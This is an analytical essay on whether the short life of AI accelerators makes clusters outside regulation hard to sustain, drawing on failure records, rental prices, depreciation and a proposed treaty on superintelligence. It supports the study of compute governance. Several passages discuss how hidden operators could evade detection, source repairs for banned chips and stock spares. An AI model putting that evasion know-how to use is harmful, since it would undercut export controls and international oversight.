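# GPU depreciation and the cost of sustaining AI clusters outside regulation

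## The argument and the terms it needs

GPU depreciation is the loss of usefulness and value in AI chips as they age, because they wear out and newer chips outperform them. Developers train and run large AI models on clusters, which are thousands of these chips networked to work on one job. To keep a cluster useful, its owner has to keep buying hardware. This is a large but routine expense for a company such as Microsoft or Amazon. An owner who lacks permission from the states that control the supply of AI chips, or who avoids seeking it, may find the expense much harder to bear.

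An argument about AI governance starts from that difference. Someone might build a cluster outside regulation once, by smuggling chips, hiding a site or choosing a country with few rules. But the hardware lasts only a few years, so the owner must then find the money and chips to replace it. If this is right, a government that controls the flow of new chips has less need to find every old one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on part of this reasoning. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes a treaty to halt work toward AI that far surpasses humans. The draft treaty treats sales of chips between member states more leniently than sales of chipmaking equipment, on the grounds that chips typically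 last only a few years while a factory goes on producing them. But it would also have states track down existing chips, on the grounds that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's computing power becomes. A hidden stock of chips matters only for as long as the chips last, but their short life doesn't limit what the owner does with them during that time.

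### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Accelerators, the chips built for AI work, lose their usefulness within three to five years. Failure records from large clusters bear on this, as do comparisons of old and new chips by speed, power use and rental price. Company accounts are weaker evidence, since they record what managers expect.
2. A cluster therefore stays useful only if its owner buys new accelerators. The evidence here is partly arithmetic (how many chips, how often, at what price) and partly the record of what people still do with old ones.
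3. Each purchase takes capital and a supplier, and an operator outside regulation can reach these only at higher cost or risk. Export rules, court cases, seizures and black-market prices all bear on this.

The conclusion is that such a cluster is much harder to sustain than to build once.

The argument's weak point is the word "useful", which has to mean the same thing throughout. If it means "able to compete with the frontier" (the largest clusters and most capable models of the day), three to five years is plausible, but the conclusion covers only owners who want to compete. If it means "able to do the work the owner bought it for", the three-to-five-year figure has to be justified by failure rates alone, because an owner who wants to run one existing model for ten years may need little more than spare parts.

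An operator who has a cluster has already found capital and a supplier, so the difficulty of the first purchase does not show that the next will be harder. The next purchase might be easier because the contacts exist, or impossible if investigators have closed the supply channel or a new generation of chips is better guarded.

Lawful and unlawful operators may differ most in their finances. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), estimated that a rack (a cabinet of servers) holding 72 recent Nvidia GPUs costs about 4.5 million dollars, including its share of land, building and equipment, and about 190,000 dollars a year to run. Three cloud providers listed rents of 6.6 to 10.1 million dollars a year for such a rack in October 2025. Allowing for discounts and idle time, the study put the payback period at around one year. As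 long as demand holds, a cloud company can therefore buy its next chips with the rent from its current ones. An operator who cannot advertise has fewer customers and may need a patron instead, though in a country where chips are scarce, even an illicit cluster might find tenants willing to pay well.

### Accelerators and their generations

An accelerator performs many simple calculations in parallel, mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the great majority of accelerators. Its accelerators descend from graphics processing units, so "GPU" has become a common word for the whole class, although some have other names, such as Google's tensor processing units. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main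 processors inside accelerators, while China's domestic supply chain is still emerging.

Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, and announced the next architecture, Blackwell, in 2024. The B200, a Blackwell chip, had just entered full production by March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Blackwell's successor is Vera Rubin, which pairs a Rubin GPU with a Vera general-purpose processor. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026, that the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack had shipped. Two weeks later, shipments exceeded 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

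Nvidia plans to release a new architecture every couple of years and an updated chip every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and the next architecture, Feynman, in 2028. At that pace, an owner who keeps a chip for three to five years will see one to three new architectures released in that time.

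The schedule may slip. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a finding by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that a circuit board problem had delayed the new rack meant for Rubin Ultra. Nvidia denied any delay, as *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive called the roadmap "on track". Delays matter here because they give the owners of old hardware more time.

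Because chip generations differ so much in computing power, analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100.

### What a cluster contains, and what outlasts the chips

Accelerators sit in servers, together with ordinary processors and memory, and a fast network joins the servers. Around them stand a building, electrical equipment and a cooling system. Carpinelli and colleagues divide the cost of one 72-GPU rack of the Blackwell generation like this:

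| Item | Million dollars per rack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack, including GPUs | 3.00 | 67% |
| Electrical systems | 0.53 | 12% |
| Liquid cooling and other climate control | 0.38 | 8% |
| Building | 0.24 | 5% |
| Land | 0.12 | 3% |
| Other | 0.24 | 5% |

A refresh, meaning the replacement of a cluster's accelerators with newer ones, mostly repeats the spending in the top line. Land does not wear out, and buildings, transformers and pipes can serve several generations of chips. On these figures, a refresh therefore costs about two thirds as much as building from scratch, provided that prices stay the same and the new racks fit the old site. They may not fit, because many H100 servers use air cooling while the 72-GPU racks need liquid cooling. An operator who moves from one to the other has to rebuild part of the cooling system and often part of the power supply.

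The figures are for US sites that buy their electricity. An operator who has to generate power, on a ship or at a concealed site, would spend more on the long-lived part of the cluster. That would make the first build more expensive and each refresh a smaller share of that cost, which narrows the gap between building a cluster once and sustaining it.

### Three meanings of chip life

When people say that a chip "lasts" four years, they may mean its physical, economic or accounting life. Suppose a taxi firm buys a car for 30,000 dollars. The car's physical life is twelve years, the time until it breaks down beyond repair. Its economic life is seven years, because by then rivals with electric cars have pushed fares so low that the car's takings no longer cover its fuel, repairs and driver, even though it still drives well. Its accounting life is five years, the period over which the firm's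 accountant charges the purchase price against profits. The accountant charges an equal share of 6,000 dollars each year, a method called straight-line depreciation. The car's value in the books therefore reaches zero after five years, while the car still runs.

An accelerator's physical life is how long it keeps working. Its economic life is how long the value of its work exceeds its running cost. Its accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price, which company filings confusingly call "useful life". Investors dispute whether the large cloud companies have set this accounting life too long.

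Only economic life depends on who the owner is. A family that bought the seven-year-old taxi could drive it for another five years, because falling fares do not affect a family. Similarly, a new chip that halves the market price of computing hurts a company that sells computing, but has little effect on an owner who cannot buy the new chip and wants the old one for private use. If anything, scarcity makes the old chip more valuable to that owner. Market evidence on economic life is therefore a poor guide to how long such an owner would keep a chip, because it comes from firms that can replace their chips whenever doing so is profitable.

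Even in the open market, owners need not scrap obsolete chips. Carpinelli and colleagues note that older chips can move to less demanding tasks. They add that replacement cycles may now be longer because the long-run improvement in chips has slowed, though heat stress may shorten them by raising failure rates.

### The reference cluster

A single example helps to compare costs. The reference cluster consists of 100,000 H100s at 40,000 dollars each, a price that includes each chip's share of the servers and network:

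100,000 × 40,000 dollars = 4 billion dollars.

The price is illustrative. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about 500,000 dollars in 2025, or about 31,000 dollars each. At that price, the total would fall to 3.1 billion. The 3-million-dollar rack in the table costs nearly 42,000 dollars per GPU, but its chips are newer and faster. Neither figure is a black-market price. If land, building, power and cooling cost as much relative to the hardware as they do in the table, they would add about 2 billion dollars to the 4 billion.

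Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which their draft would ban training a model. At the same efficiency, the reference cluster would need a little under three hours. Communication between so many chips would slow a real training run somewhat, but not enough to change the order of magnitude. The cluster is still modest by industry standards. It has about as many chips as six weeks of Vera Rubin shipments at the late-2026 rate, and each Vera Rubin chip is far more powerful than an H100.

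### Kinds of cluster outside regulation

The phrase covers four situations, and they differ in what the owner has to evade.

The best documented case is a cluster of banned chips in a restricted country. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China and dozens of other countries. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reported that Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter that began in late October 2026 excludes data-center computing sales to China. Banned chips still reach Chinese buyers, though researchers can only estimate how many. The owner of such a cluster may have the local government's full approval, along with access to its money and power grid, and lack only the permission of the supplier states.

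A site in a permissive or weakly governed jurisdiction may be only partly outside regulation. Data centers already operate in countries with hardly any rules on AI, but an operator who bought the chips openly still depends on the supplier states for further shipments and repairs. As far as public evidence shows, no frontier-sized cluster escapes both local rules and export controls.

Data centers at sea and in orbit exist only on a very small scale, and none has escaped regulation. Companies have run sealed data centers on the seabed, in waters where a state had permitted them. In orbit, according to 郑 (2026), in *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%*, a single H100 has been operating since 2025, and Google launched a prototype satellite in October 2026 to test its own accelerators. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced a 72-GPU system for orbital data centers that it is designing with SpaceX, with a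 first launch planned for 2027. Large companies run these projects under their governments' supervision, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space. A rogue cluster in orbit would need both a launch provider and a state willing to ignore the rules.

The last kind is a facility hidden from an international agreement. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today. Under their draft agreement, states would have to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and open it to inspection. Members could still replace ageing chips, though world production might be limited, and sales to states outside the agreement would face a presumption of refusal. Short hardware life would hurt a hidden operator most under such an agreement, because inspectors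 would track every new chip from the factory onward.

Larger sites are also harder to hide. The same researchers judge that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to conceal because of their bulk and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be difficult to find. The reference cluster is at the top of that range, so an owner who depended on secrecy would probably have to build a much smaller one, and would spend correspondingly less on replacement chips.

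## How long accelerators physically last

An owner who only wants to keep an existing cluster working needs to replace only the chips that break. The number of replacements depends on the attrition rate, the share of chips that fail permanently in a year. Reported rates range from under 1 percent to 9 percent, and a popular claim that chips last one to three years implies a far higher rate. Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

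### What goes wrong in an accelerator

An accelerator such as the H100 has several parts, each of which can fail. Its processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. A circuit board holds the package and the power circuitry, and fans or liquid remove the heat.

Memory faults often start with a flipped bit, a stored 0 that turns into a 1 or the reverse. Error-correcting code repairs a single flipped bit. If two bits flip in the same word of memory, the code can detect the fault but not repair it, and the program using that memory usually crashes. The A100 and H100 can then keep working by swapping the bad row of memory for a spare one, which is called row remapping. A chip can do this at most 512 times, and remapping fails once the spare rows in that part of the memory run out. A chip that keeps failing this way needs replacing.

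Other faults arise outside the memory. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The server could no longer reach some of its GPUs (they "fell off the bus"). Common causes are a loose connection or a contact broken by repeated heating and cooling. A small control processor on the A100 often hung until someone restarted the server. Errors also occurred on the link to the unit that regulates the chip's power and clock speed.

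Most such errors leave the chip usable. Delta's A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and its staff replaced four of the GPUs over 895 days. A single error can stop a job running on thousands of chips, so engineers who train large models record many "GPU failures" without discarding many GPUs.

### Meta's training run and the 9 percent figure

The most quoted failure data come from Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A training job on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of the stops for maintenance such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. (The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent.) Software bugs, network equipment and host maintenance caused most of the rest.

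The "9 percent" comes from adding the two GPU figures, dividing by the number of chips and scaling up to a year:

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09.

In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, an essay on loans secured by GPUs, McNulty (2026) inferred from Meta's data that data-center GPUs "fail at roughly 9% annually", or about 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000. Zeoli (2026) objected in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta had counted interrupted jobs rather than replaced cards, and that most memory errors are resolved by remapping the faulty memory row and restarting.

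Other training runs support this objection. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the developers of the BLOOM language model saw one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs. By the same arithmetic, their failure rate would be 14 to 27 percent a year. One bad machine can also stop a job many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, in which engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers.

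That later run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. GPU memory caused 22.9 percent of them and faulty GPU computation 7.4 percent. If each server held eight GPUs, the calculation that gave 9 percent for Llama 3 gives about 3 percent here. Meta's separate category for connected devices also includes some GPU faults, and counting the whole category would raise the figure to 5 percent. Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in faulty GPU computation to fixes for particular faults and to quicker isolation of misbehaving GPUs. Because the interruption rate depends so much on how the operator runs the cluster, it is a poor measure of how long GPUs physically last.

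Even so, we don't know how many of Meta's chips died. The Llama 3 team needed significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, but that doesn't necessarily mean nearly all the chips recovered, because automated tools can drop a server with a dead GPU from the job and leave the repair for later. The replacement rate in that run was probably well below 9 percent, but the interruption counts aren't enough to estimate it more precisely.

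Interruptions also waste computing time, and larger jobs lose a greater share of it. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at around 100,000 GPUs, the size of the reference cluster. If every chip has to stop and restart together, each recovery takes up to 10 minutes, and the cluster does useful training only 44 percent of the time. They raised this to 80 percent by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that the other groups keep working while one restarts. An owner outside regulation who wanted to train on that scale would need engineers able to build something similar. Faults are less disruptive when running a finished model, because the owner can run many separate copies and a fault stops only one of them.

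### Records of replaced chips

Delta supplies the best direct evidence, because Cui and colleagues report actual replacements. Of its 448 A100s, four needed replacing in 895 days, all because they would no longer start. Of its 608 H100s, two needed replacing in 146 days, after memory errors that remapping could not fix. Dividing replacements by chip-years of service gives:

- A100: 4 / (448 × 895/365) ≈ 0.36 percent a year
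- H100: 2 / (608 × 146/365) ≈ 0.82 percent a year

Six replacements are too few to give a precise failure rate. If failures are independent and random, the two H100 replacements are consistent with any true rate from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year, and the four A100 replacements with about 0.1 to 0.9 percent. The A100s were also busy only about half the time, and the H100s less than that, whereas a company training models keeps its chips busy for most of the day. The H100s were also new, so their record doesn't cover failures in old age.

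The H100s' memory is a weak point. Cui and colleagues found one uncorrectable memory error per 88,768 hours of H100 operation, or about ten years, against one per 283,271 hours for the A100. They attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, which has 96 gigabytes against the A100's 40 but the same limit of 512 remappings. The H100s did better in other respects. Their control processors hung three times in the whole period, against 3,857 times for the A100s.

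Delta may also be unusually reliable. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two other American supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter, covering 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation. The rate of double-bit errors on Polaris was over 2,500 times Delta's. Bursts of errors from a few chips account for some of that gap, since fewer than 0.53 percent of the GPUs in all three machines had any double-bit error. But an operator can't assume Delta's replacement rate would hold elsewhere.

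The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had a much larger fleet, with 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examined its logs from January 2020 to May 2022. Only 112 of the GPUs, or 0.4 percent, had a double-bit error. Of those, 33 had more than one, and the laboratory took 11 of the 33 out of service. Zeoli spreads the 0.4 percent over five and a half years of operation, but the study covers less than two and a half. The study also counts only memory errors, so a GPU that failed because of a broken board would not be among the 112.

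In the Summit logs, the monthly number of double-bit errors stayed about level throughout, with no sign that the memory was wearing out in its second to fourth years. Errors were associated with large swings in power draw and were more common on heavily used GPUs, but they had no significant link with high temperature. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between errors and temperature, power or use on their three machines.

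Cooling may still matter over a longer period. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* (Goedecke) describes survival data from Titan, Summit's predecessor, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and GPUs in the lowest section lasted longer than those at the top. Over 95 percent of the GPUs in the lowest section survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent still worked in the positions nearest the bottom, compared with somewhat over 60 percent in the highest positions. Average losses were therefore at most 1.8 percent a year near the bottom and 8.5 percent at the top. A rate near 9 percent, though a misreading of Meta's data, is thus plausible for ageing chips in a poor position. A concealed site with makeshift cooling might have similar losses.

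### How long operators keep their chips

Few public studies count replacements, but many operators disclose how long they keep GPUs in service. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that GPUs at Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, spend five to six years in intensive use, running 85 to 94 percent of the time, and then several more years on lighter work. Those figures describe the center's actual practice, but the paper's ten-year total for its H100s, which date only from 2024, is an assumption. Summit was due to close after its fifth year, in 2023, but managers kept it on because it was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the country and scientists wanted to use it, according to *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024), an account by OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that ran it.

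Commercial clouds have kept some GPUs even longer. According to Zeoli, Google closed its last P100 instances (rented virtual machines) on September 21, 2026, when the P100 was nine years old. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025 at eight years, and the older K80 left both clouds at about seven. None of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* noted that Azure had scheduled its own P100 instances to end in August and September 2023, about three years before Google's, which looks like a difference in business plans. The A100, launched in 2020, may well stay in service as long. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029.

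A retirement date shows only that some chips lasted that long. A cloud provider could lose a third of its P100s and still offer the rest. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs, its own accelerators, at full utilization, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired an A100 server. Neither company gave a survival rate, and both benefit if investors believe that chips last. Still, taken with the Delta and Summit data, these long service lives make it hard to believe that intensive use destroys most chips within three years.

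### The claim of one to three years

Many people believe that GPUs in data centers last only one to three years. In August 2026, Sayers attributed this to constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an influential post on a Princeton University blog, had earlier attributed the same range to "technical analyses". For physical wear, the post cites one unnamed Google architect, who thought that GPUs at 60 to 70 percent utilization survive one to two years, or three at most.

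Goedecke traced the quotation to October 2024, when an anonymous investor posted a screenshot of an interview on Twitter. In it, the architect said of GPUs under constant high utilization, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". The screenshot resembles others from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke points out that such experts have a reason to sound certain, and that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it. The figure spread after Tom's Hardware reported the post, so many later repetitions trace back to one person's estimate, which he gave without supporting data.

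The estimate also conflicts with the records. If GPUs lasted three years at most, Oak Ridge would have had to replace all of Summit's 27,756 GPUs at least once, and Goedecke found no sign of such a purchase. Even at the inflated 9 percent failure rate, 76 percent of chips would still work after three years. Newer chips draw more power than the V100, so they could be less durable, but nobody has published replacement figures close to what the estimate implies. Kshirsagar's range makes more sense as an economic life, since the post also argues that much faster chips make three-year-old ones uncompetitive.

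### Attrition in the reference cluster

If chips fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs or replaces them, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀ · exp(−λt),

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the attrition rate. In the reference cluster, a rate of 1 percent a year leaves 100,000 × exp(−0.01 × 5), or about 95,100 chips, after five years. At 9 percent, the exponent is −0.45 and about 63,800 remain.

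| Attrition rate per year | Where the rate comes from | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | Delta's A100s | 98,200 | 96,500 |
| 0.82% | Delta's H100s | 96,000 | 92,100 |
| 1% | Round figure for a well-run site | 95,100 | 90,500 |
| 3% | Upper end of the range for Delta's H100s | 86,100 | 74,100 |
| 9% | Llama 3 interruptions, read as dead chips | 63,800 | 40,700 |
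| 33% | An average life of three years | 18,900 | 3,600 |

The ten-year column is much less certain than the five-year one. The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail in the coming year than a new one. Summit's steady error counts support this assumption for the middle years, but Titan's less well-cooled GPUs seem to have failed faster in their second three years than in their first. The H100 only came out in 2022, so nobody has seen one reach five years.

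Failures would also be scattered across servers, which usually hold eight H100s each. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, about 67 percent of servers would still have all eight chips after five years (exp(−0.01 × 5 × 8) ≈ 0.67). At 9 percent, only 3 percent would. Technicians can fix most of these gaps by moving working chips from one damaged server to another, as Summit's staff sometimes did. A site without technicians would lose more computing power than the table suggests, at least for jobs that need whole servers.

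At a well-run site, physical failure alone is little reason to replace a cluster within five years. If 1 percent of chips fail each year, the owner could cover the expected losses by buying about 5,000 spares with the original cluster.

### Running without the maker's support

Most of the records above come from institutions with manufacturer support. They can return chips that fail early under warranty, order genuine parts and install new drivers (the software that controls the chip). Owners of banned chips have to find substitutes for all of these.

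Software updates affect reliability. Cui and colleagues think that driver upgrades probably contributed to the H100s' better record with the control processor and the links between GPUs. Even lawful owners eventually lose updates. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from version 13.0 of CUDA, its programming platform. An unsupported chip can still run its existing software, but its owner may have trouble running new programs that require a newer version or getting fixes for security flaws.

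Manufacturer repair has been easier to replace. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* summarized a 2025 Reuters report on around a dozen small firms in China, mostly in Shenzhen, that said they repaired A100s and H100s, though the United States has barred sales of both to China since 2022. One firm repaired up to 500 chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers that simulated data center conditions. Another, which used to rent out GPUs, repaired about 200 a month and typically charged around 10 percent of the chip's original price. The work included replacing fans, mending circuit boards, diagnosing memory faults and testing software.

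TechRadar's "tens of thousands" of repairs a year is an extrapolation. All twelve firms together would handle 72,000 chips a year if each matched the largest, or 28,800 if each handled 200 a month. The two firms with stated volumes account for at most 8,400. None of these numbers gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many banned chips are running in China. Some of the chips have run around the clock for years, so the workshops presumably see more worn chips than Delta's staff did.

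Nvidia told Reuters that only it and its approved partners can provide the necessary service, and that running restricted chips without full infrastructure is not viable in the long term. The company has a commercial interest in that view, and customers who pay for hundreds of repairs a month evidently disagree. At a tenth of the chip's price, repairing one of the reference cluster's 40,000-dollar H100s would cost about 4,000 dollars. Repairs also reduce attrition. If 9 percent of chips broke each year and workshops saved half of them, the effective rate would be 4.5 percent, and about 79,900 of the 100,000 chips would be working after five years.

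These workshops probably cannot repair some faults. A technician can change a fan or a component on the board, but the memory stacks share a package with the processor and are very hard to replace separately. Both H100s that Delta lost had failed memory. An owner who relies on repair shops would still need spare chips, either bought in advance or taken from servers that cannot be repaired.

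## How newer chips make working chips uneconomic

Most accelerators still work after five years, but by then their owners may not want to run them. Each new generation does more work per dollar and per watt, which lowers the price of computing and the income an older chip can earn. People who say accelerators last three to five years usually have this process in mind. Yet between October 2025 and March 2026, the rent for an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by almost 40 percent.

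### From a faster chip to a lower rent

Suppose an old chip performs 100 units of work an hour and costs 2 dollars an hour to own and run, including its purchase price. Competition keeps the price of a unit near 2 cents, so the chip earns about 2 dollars an hour. Then a new chip arrives that costs 3 dollars an hour but performs 300 units. Its owner can sell a unit for 1 cent, and once enough owners have the new chip, everyone else has to match that price.

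The old chip now brings in 1 dollar an hour. That is too little to repay its purchase price, but the owner has already spent that money, so whether to keep running the chip depends on the cash cost of power, space and staff. If the cash cost is 40 cents an hour, the owner still gains 60 cents an hour. When a third generation cuts the price of a unit to a third of a cent, the old chip brings in 33 cents an hour and loses money because that no longer covers the cash cost.

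The price falls only if there are enough new chips for the buyers who want them. In a shortage, buyers who can't get new chips bid for old ones.

### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculated that the average performance per dollar of newly purchased AI chips grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as Blackwell chips took over. By the end of 2025, the GB300, an improved Blackwell chip, offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. H100 owners therefore faced little new competition for about two years before it increased sharply.

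Energy efficiency has improved by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

Both rates rely on peak speeds from specification sheets, which leave out memory and the links between chips. These matter a great deal for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips* said the world's capacity for such work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A chip can therefore become less competitive because of its memory even when its processor is still fast enough. The H200, for example, has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in late November it rented for $6.88 an hour against the H100's $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

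Better software, by contrast, helps keep older chips economic. The price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), far faster than hardware alone could explain. Much of the rest comes from better algorithms, many of which also run on old chips. An A100 that answers twice as many questions an hour can earn as much as before even if the price per answer halves. The software that accompanies new chips can also speed up the A100, according to the research firm Alpine Macro, as reported by Fortune (2025). Some gains require new hardware, however. The A100, for example, has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that many recent models use.

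### The retirement rule

A chip becomes uneconomic to run, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* puts it, when its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output. With staff and space included, the rule is to keep a chip as long as

v > c,

where v is the value of an hour of its work and c is its cash cost per hour. For a cloud company, v is the rent. For an owner who uses the chip privately, v is what the work is worth to that owner.

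There is an exception when the site has no spare power or space. An old chip then takes up room that a new one could use, and the owner should replace it if the new chip would earn more per kilowatt:

(v_new − c_new − k) / p_new > (v_old − c_old) / p_old.

Here p is the power each chip needs and k is the hourly cost of buying the new chip, spread over its life. The old chip's purchase price doesn't appear because the owner can't get it back.

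The reference cluster of 100,000 H100s shows how much difference this makes. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and GPUs use about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Each H100 therefore needs about 1.75 kilowatts in all, and the cluster needs 175 megawatts. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, or 2.5 kilowatts with its share of everything else, so the same site could power 70,000 of them. In late November 2026, a B200 rented for 9.52 dollars an hour:

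- H100s: 100,000 × 2.95 ≈ 295,000 dollars an hour
- B200s: 70,000 × 9.52 ≈ 666,000 dollars an hour

The site would cost about the same to run either way, so the new chips would bring in an extra 371,000 dollars an hour, or 3.3 billion a year. They would cost 2.9 billion dollars to buy, at about 42,000 each, which is roughly the price of a Blackwell GPU with its share of the rack. If the owner could rent out every chip at these prices, the swap would pay for itself in 11 months, even though the H100s were still earning several times their cash cost. An owner with spare power would keep the H100s and add the B200s.

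The result depends heavily on rents. If the B200's rent halved and the H100's stayed the same, the swap would take almost nine years to pay off, so the owner would do better to keep the old chips.

An operator outside regulation may also be short of power, especially at a hidden site. But an operator who can't get new chips can't replace the old ones, so only the first condition applies. Expensive power makes that condition harder to meet. An A100 needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the site's other power use, so running one on a generator at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost 40 cents an hour, about five times what a large American site might pay.

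### The A100 after six years

The A100 has competed with newer chips for longer than any other chip still in wide use for AI. In November 2020, Amazon charged 32.77 dollars an hour for its first server with eight A100s, or 4.10 dollars per chip. A plausible hourly price per chip in 2026 is 1.02 to 1.58 dollars, 61 to 75 percent lower.

The 2026 range is less certain than the launch price. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median advertised rent of 1.60 dollars in November 2026 for chips released between 2020 and 2023. That group includes the more expensive H100 and H200, so the typical A100 probably rents for less. Part of the fall since 2020 also comes from comparing different sellers. Amazon is a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. Sarı found in May that hyperscalers list the same GPU at three to six times the lowest price from neoclouds, smaller companies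 that mainly rent out GPUs.

A common estimate of the A100's cash cost is about 40 cents an hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 1 kilowatt of power costs 8 cents, leaving 32 cents for space, staff, repairs and idle time. Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate of the running cost of a 72-GPU rack works out to about 30 cents per GPU-hour, even though its chips draw far more power than an A100. At an ordinary commercial site, 40 cents is therefore a cautious estimate, and the A100 still earns about 2.5 to 4 times that much.

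Hardware progress alone would have predicted a much lower rent. Without the correction for inflation, Epoch AI's rate of improvement per dollar is 45 percent a year. If the A100's rent had fallen in step since its launch, it would now be

4.10 / 1.45⁶ ≈ 0.44 dollars an hour,

which is barely above its cash cost. The calculation assumes that the rate for 2023 to 2025 also held before and after, but the gap is large enough to suggest that software, scarcity or both have kept the A100 profitable.

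Resale prices are harder to interpret. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, listed new A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory at 10,000 to 12,000 dollars and refurbished ones at about 7,800. One Reddit commenter had seen used cards at 2,000 to 4,000. Even at the low rent of 1.02 dollars an hour, an A100 rented constantly would earn about 5,400 dollars a year after cash costs, so a buyer who paid 4,000 would recover the price in about nine months. If that return were easy to get, other buyers would already have pushed the price up. A used card may have no warranty, and its buyer still needs a server, a network and tenants. Laurent warns that the listed figures are asking prices from particular sellers, which do not establish a general discount for used chips.

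### H100 rents since 2023

People often say that an H100 rented for more than 8 dollars an hour in 2023. That was true of some on-demand prices, which customers pay when they rent by the hour without a commitment. Amazon's first list price came to about 12.29 dollars per chip. Customers who signed up for a year paid much less, as the figures in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* show:

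| Period | Composite index, dollars per hour | One-year contracts, dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | 2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
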